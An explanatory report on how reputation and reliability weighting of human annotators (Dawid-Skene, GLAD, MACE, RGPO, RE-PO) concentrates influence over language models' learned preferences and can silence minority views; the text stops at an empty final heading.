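# Reputation-weighted annotators and the concentration of influence over AI values

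## How some annotators come to have more say over an AI model

Reputation weighting gives people with good track records more say when a system combines the judgments of many. Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and companies that sell labelled data use some form of it, mostly to keep careless or malicious work from spoiling the result. Developers train language models partly on human judgments, so if some people's judgments count for more, the model will tend to reflect their tastes and values more than other people's.

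An annotator is a person, paid or volunteer, whose judgments developers use to train or evaluate an AI model. A contributor is someone who writes, edits, votes or rates on a platform, whether or not anyone intends the result for AI training. A reputation score is a number computed from a person's past contributions that affects what they may do or how much their judgments count.

### From a judgment to a model

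A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. After this pre-training it will continue almost any passage, including abusive and false ones, so developers train it further to give answers that people judge better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) breaks into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, annotators rank several possible answers. Second, if more than one annotator ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

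Annotators usually rank answers by reading two and picking the one they prefer. The records of these choices are called preference data. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that choices are used because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. The chosen answer may still be wrong, because the annotator only judged it better than the other.

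To turn choices into scores, developers commonly rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a recent family of reasoning models, sets it out for a reward model that learned from pairs of answers. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, on average across all the comparisons in the dataset. Every comparison counts equally in that average, whoever made it, so an annotator who made a tenth of the comparisons accounts for a tenth of what the reward model has to fit.

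That one score combines everything the annotators cared about. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the subject, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's own psychology and culture. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an account of early work at the AI company Anthropic, reports that scores from a reward model trained only on helpfulness choices predicted very accurately how often people would prefer one answer to another. It adds that a model with higher scores will please its users only if the annotators represent those users well.

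Not every model goes through all four steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, also covers feedback from AI, rewards that a program can verify, and direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so outsiders can't tell how large a role human annotators still play in training them.

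Human judgments also reach models without anyone hiring annotators, as when developers reuse the votes people give one another's posts on discussion sites. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an extra stage of training for reward models, using data from Stack Exchange and Reddit and vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had reverted. After that stage, the models needed fewer choices from annotators to learn the same thing. *LLUMI* (2026) applies the idea to supportive replies in Reddit's mental health communities. Its developers assembled 4,390 pairs of replies. Some pairs set a preferred comment against a less preferred one from the same thread, based on upvotes and downvotes. Others set a popular human comment against a reply from the developers' own model.

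Votes can influence what text a model is trained on. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a small classifier that filters web pages by estimating how closely each one resembles a set of good examples. The developers trained it on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary web documents. Half of the good examples came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They took the answer with the highest vote score from each thread with at least three comments, provided that the answer scored at least 5. In one comparison, the filter raised a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25, from 25.5 to 38.3.

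*Olmo 3* (2025) uses much the same method, with chatbot conversations among its examples of good text. Its classifier sorts 8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) into twenty grades of quality. The Reddit voters were picking out clear explanations for one another, but their choices now help rank web text on every subject.

### Where the inequality comes from

An annotator's weight is the factor by which a system multiplies their judgments when combining them with others'. Their influence is how much the outcome would change if someone removed or altered those judgments, which removal tests measure directly. Influence can become unequal in at least four ways, and only one of them requires unequal weights.

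Annotators must first be admitted to the pool, since people outside it have no influence at all. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers in which two annotators from each group judged every pair. The groups disagreed widely about individual pairs, but the disagreement did not show in a ranking of only six models. A developer who looked only at which model ranked higher could conclude that it made no difference whom they had hired. Such comparisons between groups are rare because few preference datasets have several annotators per item and record who gave each label.

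A system can admit every annotator but give some people's votes more weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator and uses it to adjust how much that person's choices shape the model. On the MultiPref dataset, the scores averaged 0.646, and most lay between 0.5 and 0.8. A few fell below 0.4, mainly because those annotators had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A low score may therefore indicate a newcomer as easily as a careless worker, and weighting votes by these scores favours people who have already labelled many pairs.

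Unequal workloads give some annotators more influence even when every judgment has the same weight. Bai and colleagues counted all comparisons equally, but when they reviewed their crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a preference dataset for which the work was spread more widely. Its 3,603 annotators in five countries had a median of 26 conversations each and a maximum of 249.

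People who check other annotators' work also have influence, and theirs leaves the least trace in the data. A developer's own researchers may label some items, treat those "gold" labels as correct, and dismiss annotators whose labels differ. A handful of gold labels can then exclude every judgment a dismissed annotator would have made later, even though the researchers who wrote them need not appear in the dataset. Bai and colleagues instead checked how sophisticated and varied their most prolific workers' conversations were, and kept a list of the workers they wanted to continue working with. On Community Notes, the social network X's scheme for adding context to posts, contributors check one another by rating the notes that others write.

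These arrangements feed one another. Passing a check brings more work, and more work gives a scoring method more evidence to go on.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a small share of people accounts for a large share of judgments, weight or influence. One measure of it is the top share, the fraction of ratings that comes from the busiest annotators. Suppose one of ten annotators gives 55 ratings and the other nine give 5 each, for a total of 100. The busiest tenth is then one person, who supplies 55% of the ratings. The top share is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the remaining ratings are divided among everyone else.

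The Gini coefficient takes every annotator's contribution into account. It runs from 0, when all contribute equally, towards 1, when one person contributes everything. To compute it, one can pick two annotators at random (the same one may be picked twice), take the difference between their numbers of ratings, and average over all possible picks. In the example, the average difference is 9. Dividing this by 20, which is twice the mean number of ratings, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45.

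The effective number, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, turns the shares into a rough head count. Here 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325, and 1/0.325 is about 3.1, so the ratings are as concentrated as if about three people had supplied equal parts. The political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced the measure in 1979 for party systems, and a guide from Trinity College Dublin warns against taking it for the actual number of parties. The same caution applies to annotators. If all 100 ratings were votes on one yes-or-no question, the person with 55 would decide it alone. The effective number doesn't show this, but a count of pivotal votes, the ones that change a result, would.

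Small changes to the example pull the measures apart:

| Group | People | Share of the top tenth | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person gives 55 ratings, nine give 5 each | 10 | 55% | 0.45 | 3.1 |
| The same, but the busiest person's ratings count double | 10 | 71% | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| The first group plus ten members who rate nothing | 20 | 60% | 0.725 | 3.1 |
| A thousand copies of the first group | 10,000 | 55% | 0.45 | about 3,080 |

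Copying every member of a group a thousand times leaves the Gini unchanged but raises the effective number a thousandfold. A high Gini alone therefore does not show that few people decide. The Gini also rises when silent members join, which matters on any platform where many accounts never vote.

Rough published figures are enough to compare the two datasets. If 20 people supply 80% of a dataset, the effective number of annotators cannot exceed about 31, however many others share the remaining fifth, because the squared shares of those 20 add up to at least 0.032. This limit applies to the Anthropic data at the time of the review. In Community Alignment, at least half the annotators completed 26 or more conversations and nobody completed more than 249. The busiest person therefore had at most about 0.5% of the total, and the effective number by conversations must be at least about 190.

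### What an annotator's judgment is for

Whether a given concentration of influence is wrong depends on why the developer asked the annotators, which none of these numbers measures. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of that reason.

Annotators may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time for. A good annotator then answers as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to defer to one who doesn't. Coyne counts InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, as an example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

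Annotators may instead supply evidence about something that the designers' own opinion does not settle. For a question of fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, the developer should look for expertise and may leave out people who lack it. If the question is what a community finds offensive, disagreement is part of the answer. The developer then needs annotators who are representative of the community, or who are unusually good at judging what it thinks, and should record the percentage on each side, not just the majority's verdict.

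On the remaining account, annotators represent the public and have authority like that of a small legislature. Their verdict gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if the designers think it mistaken. Coyne grants that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group gets it by being selected randomly or representatively, and by the developer agreeing to let the group decide. One objection is that the company never really gives up control, because it sets up the whole process. Coyne replies that governments create agencies that then operate independently of them, so a company could do the same, though this doesn't show that any particular company has.

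A developer might double the weight of annotators who agree most often with the designers' gold labels. This is good practice if the developer wants to extend its own judgment. If it wants facts, the rule helps only to the extent that the designers know the facts better than the annotators do. If it wants to learn a community's opinion, the rule biases the result towards the developer's own opinion, and if it claims to defer to the public, the rule destroys the independence on which that claim rests. Giving extra weight for agreement with other annotators works a little better, since agreement can be a sign of accuracy on factual questions, but on questions of community values it gives annotators less weight for holding minority views.

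Equal weights can also be unfair. If a group makes up 30% of the population but only 10% of the annotators, each annotator from that group needs nearly four times the weight of any other annotator to give the group 30% of the total weight. Coyne allows that both the evidence and the authority accounts may call for weighting by group.

The evidence and authority accounts can be combined, as they are in a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are selected at random. The extension and authority accounts cannot be combined, because choosing annotators for their agreement with the designers removes what would make them representatives. Coyne worries that a company may advertise the judgment of experts or the public while quietly selecting for its own, and so appear to hand over responsibility that it has kept. But a company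 can also defend extension honestly, since it leaves someone clearly answerable for what the model does and companies have a legitimate stake in how their products respond.

Coyne reads Bai and colleagues' project as a search for evidence, since the researchers let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. On that reading, it is not a serious problem that researchers and annotators agreed only about 63% of the time, though it would be if the aim were extension, with annotators applying the researchers' own judgments. It is a bigger problem that 20 people produced 80% of the data, because crowds tend to be wise when many people judge independently, and here the habits of a few could affect most of the comparisons.

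Since one model has to handle many kinds of question, Coyne recommends a separate process for each: the designers' own taste for tone, expert evidence for doses, and a representative body for political controversies. This costs more and leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict. But it does make clear that any system that scores people on their record should be judged by how far the scoring narrows the range of people whose judgments count, and whether the purpose of those judgments justifies the narrowing. That applies to statistical methods, companies' pools of paid annotators, and platforms such as Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Community Notes.

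## The Dawid–Skene method: inferring who is reliable from agreement

To give reliable annotators more weight, a developer first has to find out who they are. Developers usually can't check how often each person gives the right answer, because they are collecting labels to find the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the answers and each person's error rates together, using only the pattern of agreement among annotators. Most consensus scoring, which rates people by how often they agree with everyone's combined judgments, derives from their method.

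### Estimating error rates without the answers

Dawid and Skene's example came from medicine. Five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, working from a standard form. One of them read every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others read each form once, which gave seven grades per patient. Nobody had a list of correct grades. The method runs as follows:

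1. Guess the answers by counting votes. If five of a patient's seven grades are 1 and two are 2, start with a probability of 5/7 for grade 1 and 2/7 for grade 2.
2. Treat those guesses as true and count each doctor's errors. This gives every doctor an error matrix, a table of how often they assign each grade to patients of each true grade. Estimate how common each grade is in the same way.
3. Work out every patient's probabilities again. For each possible grade, multiply how common it is by the probability that each doctor would have given the grade they did to such a patient, then scale the results to add up to 1.
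4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The reweighting happens in step 3. A doctor who grades almost at random has little effect there, because they would be about as likely to give the same grade whatever the patient's true condition. Statisticians call the whole loop expectation-maximization, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version to the same data. They estimated that the first anaesthetist rated grade 1 patients correctly 86% of the time and as grade 2 about 10% of the time. The anaesthetists' most common errors were off by one grade. For nearly all the patients, one grade was almost certain, but the third patient had a 61% chance of being grade 2 and a 39% chance of being grade 1.

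An annotator's error matrix contains more information than a single accuracy score, and the extra information can overturn a majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators choose answer 1 and a third chooses answer 2. The first two wrongly choose 1 on 40% and 30% of the items whose true answer is 2, while the third wrongly chooses 2 on only 10% of the items whose true answer is 1. Answer 2 is also four times as common as answer 1. Given these rates, the probability that the majority is right is only 11%. Even if the two answers were equally common, the third annotator would have a 66% chance of being right.

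### What the later versions add

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items as equally hard. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), gives every item a difficulty as well as every annotator an ability. The probability that an annotator of ability α labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)),

where β is large for easy items and close to zero for hard ones. A mistake on an easy item therefore counts more heavily against someone than a mistake on a hard one. In a simulation with easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. Ability can also be negative. GLAD treats an annotator who is wrong more often than chance as "adversarial" and counts their labels as evidence for the opposite answer.

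*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model. It assumes that on each item an annotator either tries, and is then always correct, or "spams", answering from a personal habit such as always picking the first option. An annotator's competence is the probability that they try. On three sets of crowdsourced language labels with expert answers, this competence score correlated at 0.90 or more with the share of items each annotator got right. MACE recovered 93% of the answers on whether one sentence follows from another, against 90% for majority voting. On the order of events in a text, MACE recovered 94% and majority voting 93%. Both recovered 99% on word meanings, which almost everyone labelled correctly.

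MACE's assumption helps catch people who click through a task for money, but it doesn't allow for honest mistakes or differences of opinion.

### The case for weighting

Nitzan and Paroush proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that equal votes waste information when a question has a right answer. A group deciding a yes-or-no question is most often right if it weights each member's vote by log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the member is correct. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) states the conditions: the members err independently, their accuracies are known, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand.

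The formula follows from ordinary probability. A yes from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of yes by 9, while a yes from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply together, so their logarithms add. Each person's weight is the logarithm of their factor. The weight is about 2.2 for an accuracy of 90%, 0.41 for 60% and zero for 50%, so one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters.

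Equal voting can make a group less accurate than its best member. If one person is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, their simple majority is right about 79% of the time. The weighted vote follows the best member and is right 90% of the time. Equal voting is also a choice of weights, and anyone who depends on the labels, such as a patient whose scan a model will analyze, has reason to object to it because it gives careless annotators as much power over the result as careful ones.

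Real annotators show the same effect. Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge whether smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or were merely social. Even specialists find the difference, which lies in a muscle around the eyes, hard to see. Judged against two certified experts' labels, majority voting was right on 115 photographs and GLAD on 125. Labelling every smile social would have been right on 102, which GLAD beat by 23 and majority voting beat by 13. GLAD was given no information about which workers were good, though some of its gain may come from modelling difficulty as well as from weighting workers.

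How much weighting helps depends on how much people differ in accuracy. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* notes that in medical diagnosis equal weights do well as long as a group's members are about equally accurate. Weights also have to be estimated from limited evidence. Someone who answered all three test questions correctly would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a less extreme weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. It avoids infinite weights but can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

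### Seven annotators and three

The method assumes that people differ only in how well they find the answer. Suppose ten annotators are deciding which posts are offensive, and seven hold one view of what is offensive while three hold another. All ten are equally careful, and each reports their own view correctly 90% of the time. The method treats the view of the seven as the correct answer because it explains more of the labels.

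The seven then match the inferred answer on 90% of items. The three match it 90% of the time where the groups agree, but only 10% of the time where they differ. If the groups differ on a quarter of the items, the three appear to be right 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of the time. Log-odds weights turn that into a large loss of say:

| Items on which the groups differ | Apparent accuracy of the three | Weight of each, relative to one of the seven | Their share of total weight | Effective number of annotators |
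|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.00 | 30% | 10 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.69 | 23% | 9.8 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.39 | 14% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 7 |

When the groups differ on half the items, three careful people get the same weight as three people who label at random. If they differed on more than half, the weights would turn negative, and a method such as GLAD would treat each of the three's labels as evidence for the opposite answer. The effective number barely changes while the minority loses half its share, so a developer who tracked only concentration could miss that loss.

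When each item gets a single label, the weights change the result less than the table might suggest, because a minority of three usually also loses an equal vote. On an item where the groups differ, the seven win outright about 88% of the time if all ten votes count equally, and most of the other cases are ties. If the three have zero weight, the seven win outright 99.7% of the time.

The damage is greater when the developer wants to know how opinion divides. On contested items, equal votes would show about 34% support for the minority's view, fairly close to the true 30%, while the weights from the 25% row would show 21%. The damage is greater still if the scores decide who gets more work. A developer who kept only annotators with an apparent accuracy of at least 75% would drop all three minority annotators, and their views would be missing from every later batch.

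The assumption of one right answer for everybody is the one that fails. Nitzan and Paroush explicitly limit their theorem to people with "identical objectives" who differ in ability. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, a later paper in the same line of work, supposes that the experts share a system of norms, and defines the correct choice as the one that best serves their common purpose. Without a common purpose, "accuracy" measures only how close someone is to the majority. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of the research, makes a similar distinction. It suggests that simple majority rule may seem fairest when members want different things, and often recommends reliability weights because people's information differs in quality.

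When items have no single correct answer, the assumption that annotators err independently also fails, and the data can show this. If the groups differ on a quarter of the items, each of the three is "wrong" 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on 0.3³, or 2.7%, of items, but they would actually be wrong together on about 18%. Careless people don't usually make the same mistakes on the same items, so errors that coincide this often suggest a shared view, or at least a shared misunderstanding of the instructions.

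The problem also affects tasks other than judging offence. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites earlier work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as more ratings came in and that random error could not explain it. MACE beat majority voting on this kind of task, but some of what a scoring method counts as error there may be a second reasonable reading.

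### What quality filters remove in practice

Many developers remove the annotators with the worst scores instead of weighting them. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists deviation from the majority as one way to find people to remove. Hovy and colleagues warned that such filtering has no natural stopping point. Removing the person who disagrees most raises agreement among the rest, whatever the quality of that person's work, so the filtering could continue until only one annotator is left.

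Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether filters catch careless workers or dissenters. The test required data in which spammers had been identified by other means and their answers kept. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and earlier quality checks had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers' opinions about the work, with 40 marked as spammers. The researchers scored everyone separately with MACE, average agreement between pairs of annotators, and CrowdTruth, which discounts disagreement on ambiguous items. Then they removed the lowest scorers, a few more each time.

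The filters did best when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of annotators. On the harmful-language data that is about five people at most, so at least fourteen of the nineteen spammers stayed in. On the opinion survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. When the researchers removed more than about 5%, the average labels drifted from those of the genuine annotators under every method, and the variety of opinion generally shrank. CrowdTruth reduced that variety fastest, even though its designers meant it to allow for ambiguity.

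The filters failed because they mainly catch people who answer at random, and few of the spammers did. Most gave answers that were statistically similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out were usually repetitive, and someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people quite often. Fleisig and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial spammers. All the methods were good at catching those who answered at random, but only MACE caught those who always gave the most common answer, and only on the harmful-language data. A thoughtful person with unusual opinions can therefore score worse than someone who isn't reading the questions.

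Two datasets can't establish a safe percentage for every task, and the earlier checks may have mislabelled some people as spammers. But the results show that on questions of opinion, agreement filters remove genuine dissenters as well as careless work, and stricter filters remove more dissenters. Text filters can have a similar effect. A dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) described quality filters that threw out African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it wasn't "perfect English".

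### Known answers and several truths

One remedy is to measure annotators' care separately from their opinions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking at how long people spend on the task and how they do on unambiguous test questions. Both GLAD and MACE can use such "gold" questions by fixing their answers in advance. In the example of the seven and the three, all ten people would score 90% on gold questions drawn only from items on which the groups agree, and the three would get back their 30% of the weight.

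The choice of gold questions then matters a great deal. Suppose the developer shares the view of the three and draws gold questions from all the items, a quarter of which are contested. The three now score 90% and the seven score 70%. Log-odds weights give the three about 53% of the total, so they could outvote the other seven because the answer key reflects the developer's view. A developer who wants to avoid this has to know which items are contested before choosing the gold questions.

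Gold questions also need to be numerous. Someone who gets 80 out of 100 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 72% to 88%, and the weight for 88% is twice the weight for 72%.

Another remedy is to let the model infer a separate correct answer to each item for each group of annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE in this way, and estimates annotators' competence by comparing their labels with their own group's answers rather than a single answer for everyone. The researchers simulated 150 annotators split 80 to 20 between two groups, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and MACE all became worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy on the majority's. Its competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true competence,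 against 0.58 for MACE.

That remedy needs a lot of data from small groups. With a minority of 30%, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy on the minority's answers from five labels per item, but with a minority of 10% it would have needed more than fifteen. On real labels, grouped by annotator characteristics such as age and race, it improved a model's predictions of what each group finds polite but made no significant difference to predictions of what they find offensive. Ivey and colleagues suspect that the disagreements about offensiveness didn't follow those group lines. The seven and the three might differ in whether they mind swearing rather than in age, and a questionnaire about age would miss that.

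Developers can look for the groups in the labels themselves. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree and models the clusters, which takes fewer resources than training a separate model for every person. This approach uses the errors that annotators share, which Dawid and Skene's model cannot explain. But a cluster can also consist of people who share a bad habit, such as always choosing the first option, so the method still needs an independent check that annotators are working carefully.

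Modelling every annotator separately avoids having to draw group boundaries, but the models predict some annotators better than others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) compared such models across several datasets and found that they predicted people less accurately the more those people disagreed with others. The researchers had expected the amount of data on each person to matter most. The models did worst on frequent dissenters, whose views they are meant to keep from being lost in a majority vote.

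## Reliability weights in preference training

A developer who trains a language model on preference data has to decide how much each choice should change the model, and estimates of annotator reliability can help to set that amount. The simplest way is to add one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry formula. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several models in which the probability that an annotator picks A over B is

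1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))),

where β measures how closely that person's choices follow the rewards. If A leads by one point, someone with a β of 2 picks A 88% of the time, someone with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 0 picks at random.

The rewards r(A) and r(B) are the same for every annotator, so the model assumes that all annotators would rank the answers in the same order if they judged perfectly. No value of β can therefore describe a careful annotator who has different preferences. Suppose an annotator follows their own ranking with a β of 1, but that ranking is the reverse of the shared one on a quarter of the comparisons. If the two rewards differ by one point in every comparison, this annotator's choices match the shared ranking about 62% of the time, and the model fits them with a β of 0.47. If the rankings differ on half the comparisons, the fitted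 β is 0.

An annotator with a low β can also lose work. The survey covers methods that select which annotator to ask, preferring those whose choices should be most informative. When two answers are nearly equal in reward, the information in a choice grows with the square of β, so a choice by the annotator with a β of 0.47 carries about a fifth as much information as one by someone with a β of 1. A developer who assigned work on this basis would soon stop asking the annotator with the lower β.

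As the survey points out, using one β per person is crude because an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Some newer models let β vary with the type of prompt. Others predict it from annotators' demographic or background information, which could lower the weight of a whole group because some of its members disagreed with the shared reward.

### From votes to training weights

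*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, from July 2026, handles separately the questions of which answer won and how much the comparison should count. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), needs several annotators per comparison and works as follows:

1. Run Dawid and Skene's method on the annotations, with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. An annotator's reliability score is the average of their estimated accuracies on the three labels.
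2. Take the most probable label as the result. If it is a tie, drop the comparison.
3. Set aside anyone who voted for a tie, and divide each remaining annotator's score by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Add up the weight behind A, call it P, and compute the entropy H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P). Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one side and 1 when the sides are equal. The agreement score is s = 1 − H.
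5. Turn s into a training weight, ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how steeply the weight rises and is normally 1. Multiply the comparison's effect on training by this weight.

As a side effect, step 1 penalizes annotators who never call ties. Even if they pick the right winner every time, their accuracy on ties is zero, so they can't score above 0.67. The average score on MultiPref was just below that, so some of what looks like middling reliability there may be a reluctance to call ties.

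### One annotator against two

Suppose three annotators have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first prefers A and the other two prefer B. B would win an unweighted vote by two to one, but A wins the weighted vote with 80% of the weight. The effective number of annotators is about 1.5, and even that overstates how widely the decision is shared, since the first annotator would win however the other two voted.

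Step 3 is unlikely to produce weights this unequal. Even an annotator with a score of 0.8, the top of MultiPref's usual range, gets only 44% of the weight against two with scores of 0.5, the bottom of the range. But one annotator can still outvote two others in step 2, as in the earlier example, where one person is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. If A and B win equally often overall and ties are ignored, the odds in favor of A are 9 divided by 1.5², or 4 to 1, which is again a probability of 80%.

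In that case, step 2 selects A as the winner even though step 3 gives A's only supporter less than half the weight (43%). The agreement score doesn't reflect this conflict, because entropy depends on how lopsided the vote is, not on which option won. The model would train towards A, though with a low training weight.

The table gives the training weight for several splits. The last column is based on weights stretched to run from 0 to 1, which is one reading of an appendix that mentions normalising them to that range.

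| Weight behind each answer | Agreement score | Training weight | Stretched to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 67% and 33% | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without stretching, the formula gives an evenly split comparison 57% of the effect of a unanimous one. With stretching, an evenly split comparison has no effect, and a three-to-one majority has a quarter of the full effect. Either way, the model learns least from comparisons on which annotators disagree. RGPO also drops 29% of comparisons on MultiPref as ties, while an equal vote drops 12%.

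There is a good reason to give close votes less weight. Ordinary training treats a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-nil vote, so the model learns a narrow majority's taste at full strength. Reducing the weight of close votes protects the minority from that, but it doesn't teach the model the minority's view. The model's behavior on contested questions will depend more on its earlier training and on whatever carries over from undisputed questions. In the paper's examples, annotators agreed about which explanation of a geometric figure was better and split two to two over advice on keeping food warm. According to the paper, factual and mathematical tasks tend to get high weights, and creative writing and personal advice low ones.

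### What the gains show

The researchers tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. They used only the ratings for helpfulness. The baselines were direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, all trained with annotators' votes weighted equally. The researchers used each method to train two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which a language model judges which answers are better.

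RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 were with SimPO, which had done very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. In a more typical case, Llama was trained with DPO on MultiPref, and RGPO raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. With the re-estimated winners but no training weights, the rate was 37.5%, so most of the gain came from changing which answers counted as winners and which comparisons were kept.

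HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone whose rating was listed first as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but the gains on HelpSteer2 can't show that RGPO identified reliable individuals.

The study did not check whose views lost weight. MultiPref would have let the researchers compare at least crowdworkers with experts, but they reported only the overall spread of scores. They say the estimated preference isn't meant to impose a single objectively correct answer, but the model still trains on one winner per comparison. It could get a better score from an AI judge even if some annotators had lost most of their influence.

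### Scoring annotators against the model itself

Most preference datasets have only one annotator per comparison, so there is no vote to weight. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead compare each label with the predictions of the model they are training. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability p, and the annotator's current reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

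pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

If an annotator with a reliability of 80% makes a choice to which the model gave a 10% probability, the formula gives a 31% chance that the label is correct, so training pushes mostly towards the answer the annotator rejected. The annotator's new reliability is the average of these chances over all their labels. Someone who often disagrees with the model therefore gets a lower reliability, and their next disagreement counts for less.

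RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 percentage points and also helped on MultiPref. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent, so leaving the data uncorrected has a downside too. But like Dawid and Skene, they assume that every comparison has one correct answer, which they call the "noise-free preference".

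*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight, regardless of who made it. At a weight of 1, the model trains on the label as given, at ½ it learns nothing from the label, and at 0 it trains on the opposite label. Only labels that contradict the model's predictions can lose weight. The trained model's win rate did not fall as the researchers raised the share of labels they flipped from 10% to 30%.

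They also proved a limit on all such methods. Even someone who knew everybody's true preferences couldn't always tell from one label whether it had been reversed. With even odds beforehand, they would be wrong 27% of the time if one answer scored one point higher than the other, and 12% of the time if it scored two points higher. People choose the lower-scoring answer that often anyway, so one label isn't enough to tell whether its author made a mistake, found the choice close, or holds a minority view. In the flipping experiment, every reversed label was an error because the researchers had reversed it themselves, but the method would also reverse a sincere dissenter's label.

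### Agreement with oneself

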